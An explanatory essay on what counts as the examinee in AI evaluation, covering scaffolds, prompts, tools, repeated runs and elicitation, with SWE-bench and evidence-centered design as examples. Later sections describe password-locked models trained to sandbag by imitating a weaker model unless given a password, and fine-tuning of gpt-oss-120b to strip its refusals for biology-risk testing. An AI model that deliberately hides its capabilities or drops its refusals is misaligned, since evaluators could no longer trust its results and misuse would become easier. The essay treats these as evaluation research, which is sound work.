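# Choosing the examinee in AI evaluation: weights, prompted models, agents and inference budgets

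## Evidence-centered design and its idea of a student

AI evaluation means giving AI systems tasks, scoring their responses and drawing conclusions about what the systems can do. The examinee is whatever those conclusions are about, such as the pupil in a school exam. In AI evaluation it may be a trained language model, the model with a particular set of instructions, or the model inside software that lets it run programs and retry after a mistake, so two evaluators can name the same model in their reports and have tested rather different things.

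For example, SWE-bench Verified, a widely used programming test, consists of 500 problems from open-source Python projects. For each one, the system under test receives the project's code and a description of what needs fixing, and has to change the code so that it passes hidden tests. When Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025) ran Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, it solved around 33% of the problems. The best public entry known to use the same model had solved 62.2%.

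The two entries used different scaffolds, the software that gives a model tools, memory and a loop for acting in steps. Pimpale and colleagues kept theirs as simple as they could, with a command line, a Python shell, a file editor, and a cap of 50 messages and 2 million tokens (the word fragments that models read and write). They explain that the top scaffolds typically give the model more to work with or let it use more computation. Many also build in knowledge of the benchmark, such as separate prompts for isolating the bug, writing test cases and retrying.

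Both figures are long out of date as measures of what AI can do. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) puts the best score at 80.9% and recommends dropping the benchmark, because many of its tests reject correct fixes and models have been trained on its problems. But the question of what each figure describes remains.

Pimpale and colleagues call 33% a low-elicitation result and 62.2% a high-elicitation one, where elicitation means bringing out the performance a model is capable of. On that reading, both scores measure Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and the lower one understates its ability by some elicitation gap. But one could also treat 62.2% as the score of a product that contains Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and credit part of that score to the product's engineers. Vals AI, a company that runs benchmarks, points out that SWE-bench tests the model and the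 harness (another word for the scaffold) at the same time. For this reason, the SWE-bench team keeps two rankings. One admits any system, and the other, called Bash Only, runs every model in the same minimal loop with only a command line.

### A test as an argument

Evidence-centered design is a method in educational testing for working out what a score is evidence of. Robert Mislevy, Linda Steinberg and Russell Almond developed it in the late 1990s at Educational Testing Service, an American testing organisation. They treated a test as an argument from what students say, do or make in a few particular circumstances to a conclusion about what they know or can do more generally.

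Mislevy and Haertel, in *Implications of Evidence-Centered Design for Educational Testing*, describe the parts of the argument in terms from the philosopher Stephen Toulmin. The claim is a statement about the student, such as that she can design an experiment. The data are her performance and the important features of the task, including its constraints and the resources she had. The warrant is the reasoning that makes these data evidence for the claim. Alternative explanations, which count against the warrant, are other reasons she might have done well or badly. Arieli-Attali, Ward and colleagues (2019), in *The Expanded Evidence-Centered Design (e-ECD) for Learning and Assessment Systems*, give the example of a child who fails a fractions test because of weak reading. Reading is then an auxiliary demand, meaning that the task requires it but it is not part of the ability being tested.

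One such claim is that Claude 3.5 Sonnet can fix about a third of such programming issues. The data are the code changes that passed and the tools and limits of the run. The warrant is that a change which passes the hidden tests has fixed the issue. There are also alternative explanations for the results. Some failures may come from the 50-message cap or the plain file editor. Others may come from the tests. When OpenAI audited 138 problems that one of its models did not solve consistently, at least 59.4% had material flaws in their tests or descriptions. A success may reflect a fix that the model saw in training. The 62.2% entry may also reflect a person's knowledge of how SWE-bench problems go, written into the prompts.

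Designers turn the argument into a working test with three linked models, which Shute's *The Essence of ECD* illustrates with tennis. The competency model names the attributes to infer, such as forehand, backhand, serve and footwork, and how they combine. Footwork gets the most weight because a good stroke depends on it. Many writers call this the student model, but Shute uses that term only for the version filled in with current beliefs about one player. The evidence model defines how to score what the player does and how to update those beliefs. A player who earns 3 of 6 points on a forehand rubric is rated "medium", and a statistical network uses that result to update the estimates of her strokes and overall skill. The task model specifies the situations that should produce the evidence. For tennis, that means playing on a court rather than writing an essay, and choosing the court's surface.

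The task model also includes help given during the test, which changes the claim that success supports. Mislevy and Haertel describe a school science project whose items ask pupils to build an explanation from evidence, with more or less prompting. Success on an item with little prompting is evidence that a pupil can construct an explanation unaided. More prompting makes the item easier, and success is then evidence only that the pupil can supply an explanation once given the format. Educators call such help scaffolding, a meaning close to the one used in AI. Similarly, a scaffold that tells the model to isolate the bug, then write a test, then retry yields evidence about fixing bugs under direction.

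### Why nobody had to define the student

None of the three models defines what a student is, but this rarely causes problems in human testing, because each candidate is a single person. An examiner cannot separate a candidate's memory, habits and knowledge, and nobody can retake the exam with the same knowledge and a different temperament. The person who takes the exam is also the one who later holds the certificate and does the job. Calculators, dictionaries and extra time raise doubtful cases, but examiners can settle these with rules about test conditions, without asking who the candidate is.

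Shute's discussion of court surfaces shows how far this idea applies. Rafael Nadal's record is much stronger on clay than on grass or hard courts, so an assessor who watched only grass matches would underrate him and one who watched only clay might overrate him. Watching him on several surfaces solves this problem because everyone agrees that the same player played all the matches.

Psychometric models add an assumption about time. Arieli-Attali and colleagues note that the trait under measurement counts as fixed while the test lasts, much as a bathroom scale takes a person's weight at one moment. The simplest competency model contains a single such trait, the latent ability θ, an unobserved quantity that testers infer from a pattern of right and wrong answers. The Rasch model, which takes its name from the Danish mathematician Georg Rasch, connects θ to the answers:

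P(correct) = σ(θ − β), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

Here β is the difficulty of the item, on the same scale as θ. An examinee with θ = 1 succeeds on an item with β = 0 with probability σ(1), about 0.73. The probability falls to σ(−1), about 0.27, on an item with β = 2, and is one half when ability equals difficulty.

Now put the SWE-bench figures in. Suppose, unrealistically, that all 500 problems have β = 0. A success rate of 33% then corresponds to θ ≈ −0.71 and one of 62.2% to θ ≈ 0.50. That looks like two examinees about 1.2 units apart. But only the difference θ − β enters the formula, so it is equally possible to keep a single θ for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and hold that the better scaffold made every problem 1.2 units easier. The two totals cannot decide between these descriptions. Somebody has to decide beforehand whether the scaffold is part of the examinee or part of the task. (If a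 scaffold helps a great deal on some problems and hardly at all on others, no single shift fits, and measurement invariance, the property that examinees of equal ability have equal chances on each item in every condition, has failed.)

### What goes into an AI configuration

Evaluators have much more to decide with a language model, because they can change almost every part separately. A configuration is one full setup that produces responses. Its core is the weights, the numbers that a model acquires in training. Developers change those weights in post-training, when they teach the model to follow instructions, decline some requests and use tools, so one base model can become several quite different models. One product name can also cover different weights. Anthropic released two sets of weights as Claude 3.5 Sonnet in 2024, so the name alone does not guarantee that the 33% and the 62.2%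 came from the same weights.

The weights are used with a system prompt, which gives standing instructions ahead of the user's request, and with decoding settings, which govern how the software picks each token from the probabilities the model computes. Temperature, for instance, controls how random the pick is. Many recent models also have a reasoning-effort setting, which controls how much reasoning they produce before they answer. Tools are functions the model can call, such as a web browser or a code interpreter. The scaffold manages those calls and controls what stays in the model's memory. The last component is the inference budget, which is the tokens, time, money or attempts the model may use while answering.

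This list is incomplete. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), guidance from a group of governments for outside evaluators, recommends recording which provider served the model. Providers may store the same weights at lower precision or accept shorter inputs, which can materially change the model's capability. The guidance also recommends stating whether safeguards were on or off, and warns that outputs vary even at temperature zero, for reasons such as how a provider batches requests.

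A full description of a configuration includes many details. Epoch AI is a research group that runs SWE-bench Verified independently. Its *SWE-bench Verified* page lists the prompt, the loop, a command-line tool and two editing tools, a limit of 2 million fresh tokens and 20 million cached ones, the 484 problems that run reliably on its machines, and an environment without network access. In February 2026, Epoch AI upgraded the scaffold, the environments and the token limits together and reran key models. The same models scored significantly higher, but because the three changes were made at once, the rise cannot be attributed to any one of them.

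### Evidence-centered design for language models

*ECBD* (Liu, Blodgett and colleagues, 2024) adapts Mislevy's scheme to language-model benchmarks. Its framework, Evidence-Centered Benchmark Design, has five modules, including a capability module, which corresponds to the student model, and a content module, which corresponds to the pool of test items. An assembly module covers which items to use, and an evidence module covers scoring and aggregation. For each module, designers must describe their choices, justify them and support them with evidence. The first of the 20 questions on the accompanying worksheet is who or what the "intended objects of evaluation" are, which designers of tests for humans could leave unasked. These objects may be models, systems or people.

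Liu and colleagues put prompting and fine-tuning in the remaining module, which they call adaptation. It derives from the presentation model in educational testing, which deals with matters like font size and the teacher's instructions. Adaptation covers far more. Adding worked examples to a prompt is still something like giving instructions, but fine-tuning has no counterpart in exam administration, because it trains the model further on examples and changes its weights.

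Liu and colleagues applied the worksheet to three well-known benchmarks and found that two of them, BoolQ and SuperGLUE, do not specify whether or how to adapt a model. Users choose for themselves, and scores obtained in different ways are hard to compare. The third, HELM, prescribes five worked examples in the prompt and uses the same examples and template for every item of a dataset and for every model. This procedure is uniform, but it may not be fair. Liu and colleagues caution that some models respond poorly to certain prompt formats, so a low score may reflect the format.

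Separating the object from its adaptation is useful, but a benchmark designer still has to decide where to draw the line. A system prompt is adaptation if the answer to the first question is "GPT-4", but part of the object if the answer is a tutoring product built on GPT-4. The designer can fill in the worksheet either way, and the choice changes which claims the same score supports.

*A Novel Psychometrics-Based Approach to Developing Professional Competency Benchmark* (Kardanova, Ivanova and colleagues, 2024) uses evidence-centered design to build a Russian-language test of pedagogy. It defines the competency in detail. Starting from Russia's professional standard for teachers, the team set out 16 content areas and three cognitive levels, and 34 experts wrote 3,936 new multiple-choice questions. The paper describes the test taker in only a few lines. It was GPT-4, accessed through OpenAI's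 API, with a system prompt that cast it as a practising teacher in Russia sitting a bachelor's-level exam and told it to return only the letters of the correct options. Temperature was 1, and top_p, which restricts the choice to the most probable tokens, was 0.

GPT-4 answered 1,541 questions correctly, or 39.2%, and Kardanova and colleagues conclude that the model knows too little for teachers to rely on it. By the standards of the field, they specified their test taker well. They don't say which release of GPT-4 they used, but a reader could otherwise come close to repeating the run. Their conclusion is about "the model", but they tested GPT-4 only when it had to answer in bare letters, with no room to work anything out in writing and no credit for a partly correct choice. They recommend item response theory, which includes the Rasch model, partly because it can predict success on questions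 a test taker has not yet seen. Such a prediction would need an ability estimate, θ, which would apply only to GPT-4 as they set it up unless someone showed that it held for other setups too.

### Four candidates

Evaluators have, broadly, four things they can mean by the examinee.

- The weights. The claim is about what the trained model can do across prompts and scaffolds. Every test of the weights passes through some configuration, so 33% and 62.2% would both be indirect evidence about the same examinee.
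- The prompted model: weights plus fixed instructions and decoding settings, answering directly. Kardanova and colleagues tested an examinee of this kind.
- The agent with tools, in which model, prompt, tools and scaffold count as one system. The 62.2% on the SWE-bench leaderboard is most naturally a score of this examinee, and the people who wrote the scaffold share the credit.
- The model under a stated inference budget. Here a score is incomplete without the amount of computation behind it, and 33% becomes the result for one model, in one simple loop, with at most 50 messages and 2 million tokens per run.

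## What counts as part of the examinee and what counts as test conditions

Many evaluators give the model they are testing a Python interpreter, a program that runs Python code. Whether the interpreter counts as part of the examinee or as a test condition depends on the claim. If the claim is that a data-analysis product can find the trend in a company's sales file, the interpreter is part of the examinee, because customers get it with the model. If the claim is that a model can set up physics problems correctly, the interpreter is a test condition, much like a calculator allowed in an exam. If the claim is that a model can multiply six-digit numbers unaided, the interpreter is a forbidden aid, because one line of code gives the answer.

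Educational testers have sorted aids like this for decades, mostly for students with disabilities, and much of their method carries over to AI.

### Skills the claim is about and skills the task needs

*Conditional Inferences Related to Focal and Additional Knowledge, Skills, and Abilities* (Mislevy, Haertel and colleagues, 2013) calls the skills that a claim concerns "focal" and any others that a task requires "additional". In an arithmetic word problem, the focal skill is arithmetic reasoning, but a student also has to see the page and read the language. If her sight is poor, the tester can supply large print, Braille or someone to read the problem aloud. The difficulty then comes from the arithmetic, as the tester intended. Giving everyone the same printed sheet would produce worse evidence, though it would look fairer, because her wrong answer might only mean that she could not see the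 question.

The task alone doesn't show which skills are focal. If a reading test is meant to show whether students can draw inferences from a passage, a tester may have the passage read aloud. If the test is also meant to cover decoding print, large print is still acceptable but reading aloud is not, because the person reading does the decoding for the student. Mislevy and colleagues add that braille needs a closer look at the test's purpose. Whether a calculator is acceptable also depends on that purpose. NCME's *Testing Accommodations for Students with Disabilities* (2025), slides from an American association of measurement specialists, lists calculator access next to large print as an accommodation. But the Center for Assessment's *A Framework to Support States in the Selection, Documentation, and Use* points out that on a test of computational skill, a calculator changes what the test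 measures.

The American testing profession's *Standards* define an accommodation as an adjustment that does not change the ability being tested. Rodriguez and Thurlow (2025), in *Realizing Fairness Through Accessibility for All Test Takers and for Specific Groups*, quote the rest of the definition, which requires accommodated scores to be comparable enough with ordinary scores that testers can combine them. Few AI leaderboards could meet that condition. Under it, a leaderboard could rank runs with and without a code interpreter together only if the interpreter did nothing except remove an obstacle.

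Testers can also check an aid by seeing who benefits from it. Rodriguez and Thurlow trace the idea to a 1994 question about whether students without a disability would gain from the same accommodation. If they would, the accommodation may be hard to defend. Later researchers relaxed this to let everybody's score rise somewhat, as long as it rises more for the students who need the help. An AI evaluator could compare how much an interpreter helps a model that counts badly and one that counts well, but the two models would differ in many other ways. It would be cleaner to use one model and compare items that need a lot of counting with items that need none. If the interpreter helps equally on both, it is probably doing some of the work the test is meant to measure.

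A code interpreter can easily do the work that a test is meant to measure. Mislevy and colleagues describe a physics simulation that students can solve by trial and error, so they may get credit for understanding Newton's laws when they don't. They also describe a student who understands the laws but cannot work the simulation. Giving a model an interpreter can prevent the second kind of error but introduce the first. A model that writes a program to try every possible answer to a puzzle has solved it, perhaps with very little of the reasoning that the puzzle was supposed to test.

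### Performance with a tool and what remains without it

Salomon, Perkins and Globerson (1991), in *Partners in Cognition*, distinguish effects *with* a technology, which occur while a person works in partnership with it, from effects *of* a technology, which stay with the person afterwards. Salomon (1998), in *Novel Constructivist Learning Environments and Novel Technologies*, gives the example of a pianist using a metronome. Playing more rhythmically while it ticks is an effect with it, and a better general sense of rhythm is an effect of it. Salomon and colleagues also ask whether ability belongs to the individual or to the joint system. One view they offer emphasises the partnership's better performance, and the other emphasises what the learner takes away.

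Perkins (1993), in *Person-plus*, argues for treating a person and her tools as one system. Perkins's example is a student of medieval history who has kept careful notes on 1066. Most theories of learning would count only what is in her head as learned, but Perkins proposes that one can also count the student plus her notebook. If she can get at an idea quickly, it matters little whether it is in her head or in the notebook. Perkins concedes that even a well-indexed notebook is not the same as well-memorised facts, and claims only that the criterion should be function, not location.

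The distinction is sharper for a language model than for a person, because calling an interpreter doesn't change the model's weights, whereas practising with a metronome changes a pianist. In the textbook *Agentic Large Language Models*, van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues (2026) note that feedback from an agent's actions reaches the weights only if somebody uses the records for further training, and after that the evaluator is testing different weights. So when a fixed model scores higher with an interpreter, the gain is an effect with the tool, and the model's arithmetic without it is no better than before.

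Perkins also warns against what he calls the fingertip effect, the belief that people will make good use of a support as soon as they have it. Students who got word processors mostly used them to correct spelling and polish style, while experienced writers used them to restructure their texts. Skill with a tool therefore belongs to the user, even when the tool is part of the test conditions. If a model has an interpreter but never calls it, or calls it with a faulty program, the failure is the model's own. An evaluator who supplies an interpreter so that the model doesn't have to count also requires it to write working Python. This adds almost no difficulty for a strong model, but for a small one it could be harder than counting.

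### When the aid is itself an AI system

Examiners of human students now face the same choice with generative AI as the aid. Gao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI as a Design Variable*, start from evidence-centered design and propose that examiners in science and engineering restrict, scaffold (in the educational sense) or require AI depending on what the exam is meant to show about the student. They worry that once an AI system may have written a physics solution, examiners can no longer tell from a correct answer whose competence produced it.

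They would restrict AI where the claim is about what students can do unaided and using AI would keep the work from showing that. They would use AI as a scaffold where it can handle peripheral demands without supplying the skill being tested. In a physics problem, for instance, AI might look up formulas while the student does the reasoning, which they compare to allowing a calculator. They would require AI where the claim is about working with AI in a discipline. The task then has to collect the student's prompts, criticisms and revisions as well as the finished answer, so that graders can separate the student's contribution from the AI's. Gao and colleagues tried two such tasks in an introductory physics course and found that graders could observe and score the relevant skills.

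If the model is the student and an interpreter is the aid, it makes sense to restrict the interpreter in the multiplication test, allow it as scaffolding in the physics test, and require it when testing the sales product. Gao and colleagues add that such decisions go out of date as AI improves, because help that was once peripheral may come to include the core of the task. Evaluators of AI should expect this too. A search tool that used to return a list of links may now return an answer written by another language model, and it would be odd to keep treating that as part of the test conditions.

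### Competence, performance and auxiliary factors

Philosophers and psychologists describe what an aid can bring out in terms of competence and performance. *Anthropocentric Bias in Language Model Evaluation* (Millière and Rathkopf, 2024) defines performance as how closely a system's behaviour matches some standard of success on a task, and competence as the system's computational capacity to meet that standard under ideal conditions. Performance can overstate or understate competence. A student who cheats performs well without competence, and an anxious student who knows the material may perform badly. Millière and Rathkopf complain that, with language models, researchers guard almost entirely against the first error, doubting the models' successes while taking their failures at face value.

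They distinguish three kinds of auxiliary factor that can make a competent model fail.

Auxiliary task demands are the most familiar. Suppose a researcher wants to know whether a model tracks subject-verb agreement, and asks it whether sentence 1, "Every child has studied", or sentence 2, "Every child have studied", is better English. The model has to make an explicit judgement about grammar and report it as a number. Models often do better when researchers compare the probabilities they assign to the two sentences. Millière and Rathkopf count the demand as real because it lowers performance, and as auxiliary because judging sentences is conceptually independent of tracking agreement.

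Test-time computational bottlenecks are limits on how much processing a model can do before it answers. A student may be unable to solve a problem in her head but solve it quickly with pen and paper. Likewise, a model can fail a problem when it has to answer immediately but solve it when allowed to write out the steps.

Mechanistic interference occurs when a model has learned a sound method but another process inside the network disrupts it. Researchers have seen this in small models trained on modular addition, the arithmetic of clock faces. Such a model can have learned a general algorithm and still get new sums wrong, because answers it memorised earlier interfere with the algorithm until further training removes them.

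Demands and bottlenecks are natural candidates for test conditions, because an evaluator can reword a question or allow more computation without changing the model. Interference, however, is in the weights, so a user gets it along with the competence. For most practical claims, it has to count as part of the examinee.

Unequal test conditions can distort even a careful comparison. Millière and Rathkopf describe a case in which humans beat language models on sentences with deeply nested clauses, but only the humans had received instructions, training and feedback. When another researcher, Andrew Lampinen, put a few examples in the prompt, the models did as well as the humans or better.

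The definition of competence does not specify which conditions count as "ideal", though. Ideal conditions for a mathematics student presumably include pen and paper but not a friend who whispers the answers. Conceptual independence is supposed to distinguish such cases. It works well for the grammar example, where hardly anyone would insist that reporting a number is part of knowing grammar, but less well when people disagree about what the ability includes.

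### Letter strings in a scrambled alphabet

In a letter-string analogy, the solver sees one string change and has to change another in the same way. If ABC becomes ABE, then MNO should become MNQ, since the last letter moves forward two places. As Millière and Rathkopf recount, Webb and colleagues found in 2023 that language models matched or beat average human performance on various such puzzles.

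Lewis and Mitchell then tried the puzzles with the alphabet in a different order. For example, if the alphabet begins X L K W R B T Q M D and XLK becomes XLR, then BTQ should become BTD. The rule is the same as before, but the models did worse, and in 2024 Lewis and Mitchell concluded that the models lacked a general competence in analogical reasoning.

Webb and colleagues replied that the scrambled version also requires counting. To get from Q to D, the solver has to find Q's position in an unfamiliar list and count forward, which language models could not do reliably without a tool such as a Python interpreter. They argued that counting was an auxiliary demand, so the failures were not evidence about analogy. Millière and Rathkopf are sympathetic. They point out that people also have to keep track of the steps but can look back at the printed alphabet, which makes counting easier for them.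 They say only that this difference could explain the gap between people and models.

The disagreement depends on whether the interpreter counts as a test condition, a forbidden aid or part of the examinee. If it is a test condition, like large print, then counting is separate from the skill being tested, and a model that solves the puzzles with an interpreter has shown that it can reason by analogy. If it is a forbidden aid, the original failures still count against the model. A respectable argument for forbidding it is that a solver who has really grasped "two places further on" should be able to apply it to any ordered list. One who manages only with the ordinary alphabet, which is all over the training data, may have learned something about that alphabet and not much about analogies. If the interpreter is part of the examinee, success shows that a model with an interpreter can solve the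 puzzles, but the disagreement was not about that combination.

An evaluator could test counting alone by asking for the letter two places after Q. If the model fails here as often as on the full puzzles, counting probably accounts for the failures. Wrong answers to the puzzles would also help. BTM is one place short, which suggests the right rule with a miscount, while BTX suggests no rule at all. If the model has an interpreter, the evaluator could read the code. If the program takes the last letter and moves it two places, the model worked out the analogy itself and used the interpreter only to look up the letter. Gao and colleagues want this kind of process record from students.

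Yet someone who considers moving along an unfamiliar order part of analogical reasoning could accept all these results and keep Lewis and Mitchell's conclusion. The remaining disagreement is about the competency model, and the test designer has to settle it in writing before anyone scores a response. The trouble with counting was specific to the models of that period, but the same disagreement arises whenever a tool supplies a skill that one reader considers incidental and another considers the point of the test.

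### One student or five

Repeated runs also make it hard to say what counts as one examinee. Evaluators often run a model several times on each problem, and it normally starts each run with the same weights and prompt and no memory of earlier runs. Five runs are therefore like single attempts by five copies of one student, made just before the exam. They are not quite five attempts by one student, who would remember the earlier ones, or single attempts by five different students.

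Philosophers have a related debate about what a user is talking to. In *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, Chalmers says it is a thread, a virtual entity that belongs to one conversation and its memory. *Where is the Mind?* (Beckmann and Butlin, 2026) sets out his reasons for rejecting the alternatives. The model itself is an abstract function that does not change during a conversation and behaves very differently across conversations. The hardware is also unsuitable, because different data centres may process successive turns of one conversation, and one chip may serve many conversations at once. A third candidate is the *virtual instance*, meaning the model as it runs in a single conversation, wherever the computing happens. Chalmers prefers threads because some products switch between a standard and a reasoning model partway through a conversation, and a thread continues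 across the switch.

Jonathan Birch argues that no single individual persists from one step of the computation to the next, because the steps share only the transcript and the weights. Beckmann and Butlin reply that a model also carries forward a great deal of its internal processing. When Llama 3 70B, an open model from Meta, predicts the token after the 101st, it draws on 64,000 links to earlier positions, each carrying 128 numbers. They take this as support for treating the virtual instance as the individual, and accept that a conversation that switches models would then contain two individuals.

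An examinee need not be a mind, so an evaluator can learn from the debate about minds without settling it. If the claim is about how a customer's next conversation will go, the natural examinee is a single conversation thread, and five runs are five examinees from the same source with one attempt each. If the claim is about a configuration, five runs are repeated measurements of one examinee. The average score is the same either way. If the claim is about a product that switches models midway, the product is one examinee, and its scores are poor evidence about either model alone.

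On either reading, statistics that treat the runs as separate evidence need the responses to be independent. For a given configuration and problem, this means that the result of one run does not change the probabilities for another:

P(both correct) = P(first correct) × P(second correct)

For repeated runs to be independent, the evaluator has to start each one with an empty conversation and a fresh random draw, restore any files the model may have altered, and not adjust the prompt after seeing the first result. The Rasch model similarly assumes that, once the examinee's ability θ and the item difficulties are fixed, success on one item doesn't change the probability of success on the next.

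Repeated runs on one problem can be independent without each adding new evidence about problems in general. Suppose a model always solves 50 of 100 problems and never solves the other 50. Five runs on each yield 500 responses, half of them correct. The standard error for generalising to similar problems is √(0.25/100), or 5 percentage points, because the later runs only repeat the first. Treating the responses as 500 separate problems would wrongly give √(0.25/500), about 2.2 points. The same mistake would lead an evaluator to predict that the model solves 97% of problems at least once in five tries, when it solves 50%.

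When an agent keeps memory between tasks, its attempts are no longer independent. Van Duijn and colleagues compare the logs and facts that a scaffold stores to a notebook, and cite an earlier argument by Chalmers and Andy Clark that a notebook someone reliably consults is part of that person's thinking. Perkins would presumably agree. If an agent works through several SWE-bench problems from one project and writes down how that project runs its tests, its later attempts benefit from the earlier ones, the order of the problems affects the score, and the examinee changes during the test.

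An evaluator can wipe the notes after every task, which makes the examinee an agent that is always new to the project. The evaluator can also restore the same prepared notes before each task, which makes them a stated part of the configuration. If the notes are instead allowed to accumulate, the whole sequence is one attempt, so ten problems in a row count as one observation of a learning agent rather than ten.

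### A test for the boundary

An evaluator can ask whether removing a component, or replacing it with something else that does the same job, would make the claim false and not just change the score. Without large print, the student with poor sight would score lower, but it would still be true that she can solve arithmetic word problems, so large print is a test condition. Without its interpreter, the sales product could no longer do what its makers claim, so the interpreter is part of the examinee.

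| Component | Claim | If someone removes or replaces it | Where it belongs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interpreter | The model can find the rule in a letter-string puzzle | A numbered list of the letters would serve as well, and the claim still holds | Test conditions |
| Interpreter | This product can analyse a sales file | Without it the claim is false | Examinee |
| Interpreter | The model can multiply six-digit numbers unaided | The claim already assumes that it is absent | Forbidden aid |
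| Notes from earlier tasks | The agent can fix bugs in a project it has worked on for a month | Without the notes the claim is false | Examinee |
| Notes from earlier tasks | The agent can fix bugs in a project that is new to it | The claim already assumes that they are absent | Forbidden aid |

The top row holds only if you have already decided that counting is not part of analogical reasoning. Lewis and Mitchell's claim was broader, and if a claim includes stepping through an unfamiliar order, the interpreter becomes a forbidden aid. If two people classify a component differently, they are probably making different claims, and it helps to write both out.

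Evaluators can also keep the aid and swap the model. If a much weaker model scores just as well with the same aid, the score probably comes mostly from the aid, however the evaluator classifies it. If a claim is supposed to hold when the aid is replaced, the evaluator can replace it and test again. For example, if a model solves scrambled puzzles with Python but fails when given a numbered list instead, the interpreter was providing more than help with counting.

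## Model weights as the examinee

In August 2025 OpenAI released gpt-oss-120b, a language model whose weights anyone can download. The released model scores 0 on Gryphon Free Response, a test of biological risk, because it refuses to answer. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) trained a version of the model to stop refusing and to get better at biology, and that version scored above the human experts.

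The score of 0 is fair for the model as OpenAI ships it, but poor evidence of what someone could do with the downloaded weights. OpenAI accepts in its *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) that tests of an open-weight release should cover the ways a malicious party could feasibly modify the model, including fine-tuning.

Claims about what a released or stolen model could be made to do are claims about its weights. So are claims about what training produced, such as the claim that a new mix of training data taught a model some organic chemistry. But weights alone don't produce a score, and different ways of getting one from them, called readings, can give very different results.

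### Asking the model and comparing probabilities

In the grammar test with "Every child has studied", an evaluator could ask the model for a judgement or compare the probabilities of the two sentences. Jennifer Hu and Roger Levy showed in 2023 that comparing probabilities can reveal knowledge that does not show up in the model's answers. In *Auxiliary task demands mask the capabilities of smaller language models*, Hu and Frank (2024) asked whether the gap between the two methods is larger for weaker models. They took the idea from research on children, who often fail a task because of its auxiliary demands. For instance, infants of six to nine months look towards objects that an adult names, long before they can say the names themselves.

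They tested 13 open models with between 1 and 70 billion parameters, from five families, in two comparisons. One set a direct question against a probability readout, on grammar and on predicting the last word of a passage. The other set free answers against a forced choice, in which the model gets credit if it finds the right option more probable than the wrong ones. The forced-choice tasks were number-pattern analogies and trick problems such as this one: a chair and a coat cost $13 together, the chair costs $10 more than the coat, so how much is the coat? (The tempting answer is $3 and the right one is $1.50.)

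The undemanding methods generally gave higher scores, and the gap shrank as models grew. The effect of model size on the gap was statistically significant for analogies, grammar and word prediction, but not for the trick problems. In the Pythia family, the gap stayed roughly flat on three of the tasks. Hu and Frank also tested one 7-billion-parameter model, OLMo, on analogies and word prediction at ten points during training. The undemanding methods detected the abilities earlier, so a researcher who only asked questions would have dated them too late.

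All 13 were base models, which have not been trained to follow instructions, so direct questions put them at a particular disadvantage. The gap may well be smaller in a model that developers have trained to answer questions. Hu and Frank used only one wording for each question, although Hu and Levy had earlier found similar results with three. The ordering also doesn't always hold. Hu and Frank cite work by West and colleagues in which models did better at free answers than at choosing between options, perhaps because the wrong options were deliberately hard.

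Forced choice can also overstate a model's ability. On the trick problems, the small models assigned slightly more probability to the right answer than to the tempting one, but much more to some third answer. Scoring that as a success credits the weights with reasoning that no user would ever see. Probability readouts are good evidence about what training produced but weaker evidence about misuse, because an attacker who has to supply the correct answer as one of the options has little use for the model. They also require access to token probabilities, so Hu and Frank could not test closed models.

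An evaluator with the weights can also alter the network's internal activity while it runs. Balasubramanian, Lin and colleagues (2026) measured the average difference in activity between a small base model and its post-trained version, translated it into the internal coordinates of a larger base model, and added it at every layer. This raised Qwen3-14B-Base's score on a mathematics test from 61.1% to 71.3% without changing its weights. Its own post-trained version scored 67.8%. They take this as a sign that the ability was latent in the larger model. It probably was, mostly, but the added signal came from a model that had already had the relevant training, so part of the 71.3% may not be attributable to the larger model's weights.

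### Fine-tuning as a way of measuring

Fine-tuning a model on a handful of examples can reveal what its weights could already do, even though it changes them, because so few examples can't contain much of a skill. If a model fails at a task, is fine-tuned on ten worked examples and then succeeds on hundreds of new problems, most of what it needed must have been in the original weights.

Testing how well fine-tuning recovers a hidden ability requires a model whose hidden ability is of known size. Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues built such models for *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (2024). They trained a capable model to answer well when the prompt contained a password and to imitate a much weaker model when it didn't. For coding, a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model learned to write code as badly as Pythia-1B when the password was absent. They then tried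 to recover the ability by fine-tuning, without using the password, and compared each method's score with the model's score when given the password.

With good demonstrations, very little fine-tuning was enough to recover the hidden performance. On tasks with long answers, such as coding and mathematics, a single demonstration often recovered most of it. Multiple-choice questions took a few hundred demonstrations, perhaps because a one-letter answer contains so little information. Training on one subject usually unlocked the others too, even though each had a different password.

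Fine-tuning worked less well when the demonstrations came from a weaker model, Llama 7B. The locked models ended up better than Llama 7B but often far below their real level. With no demonstrations and only a signal for correct answers, reinforcement learning recovered most of the coding ability. It did much worse on mathematics, where the locked model imitated Pythia-1B so faithfully that it hardly ever produced a correct solution to reward. These limits matter for models that are better than any available demonstrator, because nobody can write good demonstrations for them.

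These locks are artificial, and Greenblatt and colleagues say that naturally hidden abilities may be harder to bring out. They had trained the strong behaviour into the model shortly before hiding it, which may have made it unusually easy to recover. In small models that had the lock from the start of training, recovery took two to four times as much data. They also did not try to make the locks resist clever prompts, so the experiments don't show how often prompting would have worked.

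### If enough training can teach anything

Greenblatt and colleagues count a model as having an ability if some reasonable prompt brings it out, and a prompt is unreasonable if it supplies the ability itself. For example, a prompt may ask the model to imitate a professional translator, but it may not include a French–English dictionary. Fine-tuning needs a similar rule, because with enough data and computation, a developer could overwrite almost any set of weights, even random ones, with those of an excellent translator. If that counted as an ability of the original weights, all weights of the same size and design would have the same abilities.

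An obvious reply is to limit the training. Li and Liu (2026), in *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training*, start from the behaviours a model can already produce within a finite budget. Training that makes those behaviours more frequent is elicitation, and training that brings new ones within reach is creation. Reinforcement learning usually includes a penalty for moving away from the original model, and in that case the ideal result is

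q(y) ∝ p₀(y) · exp(R(y)/β)

Here p₀(y) is the original model's probability of giving response y, q(y) is the probability after training, R(y) is the reward and β is the strength of the penalty. Suppose the original model answers correctly once in 1,000 tries, and the reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. The trained model is then right about 96% of the time with β = 0.1 and about 13% of the time with β = 0.2. If p₀ were zero for the correct answer, no reward could make the trained model give it.

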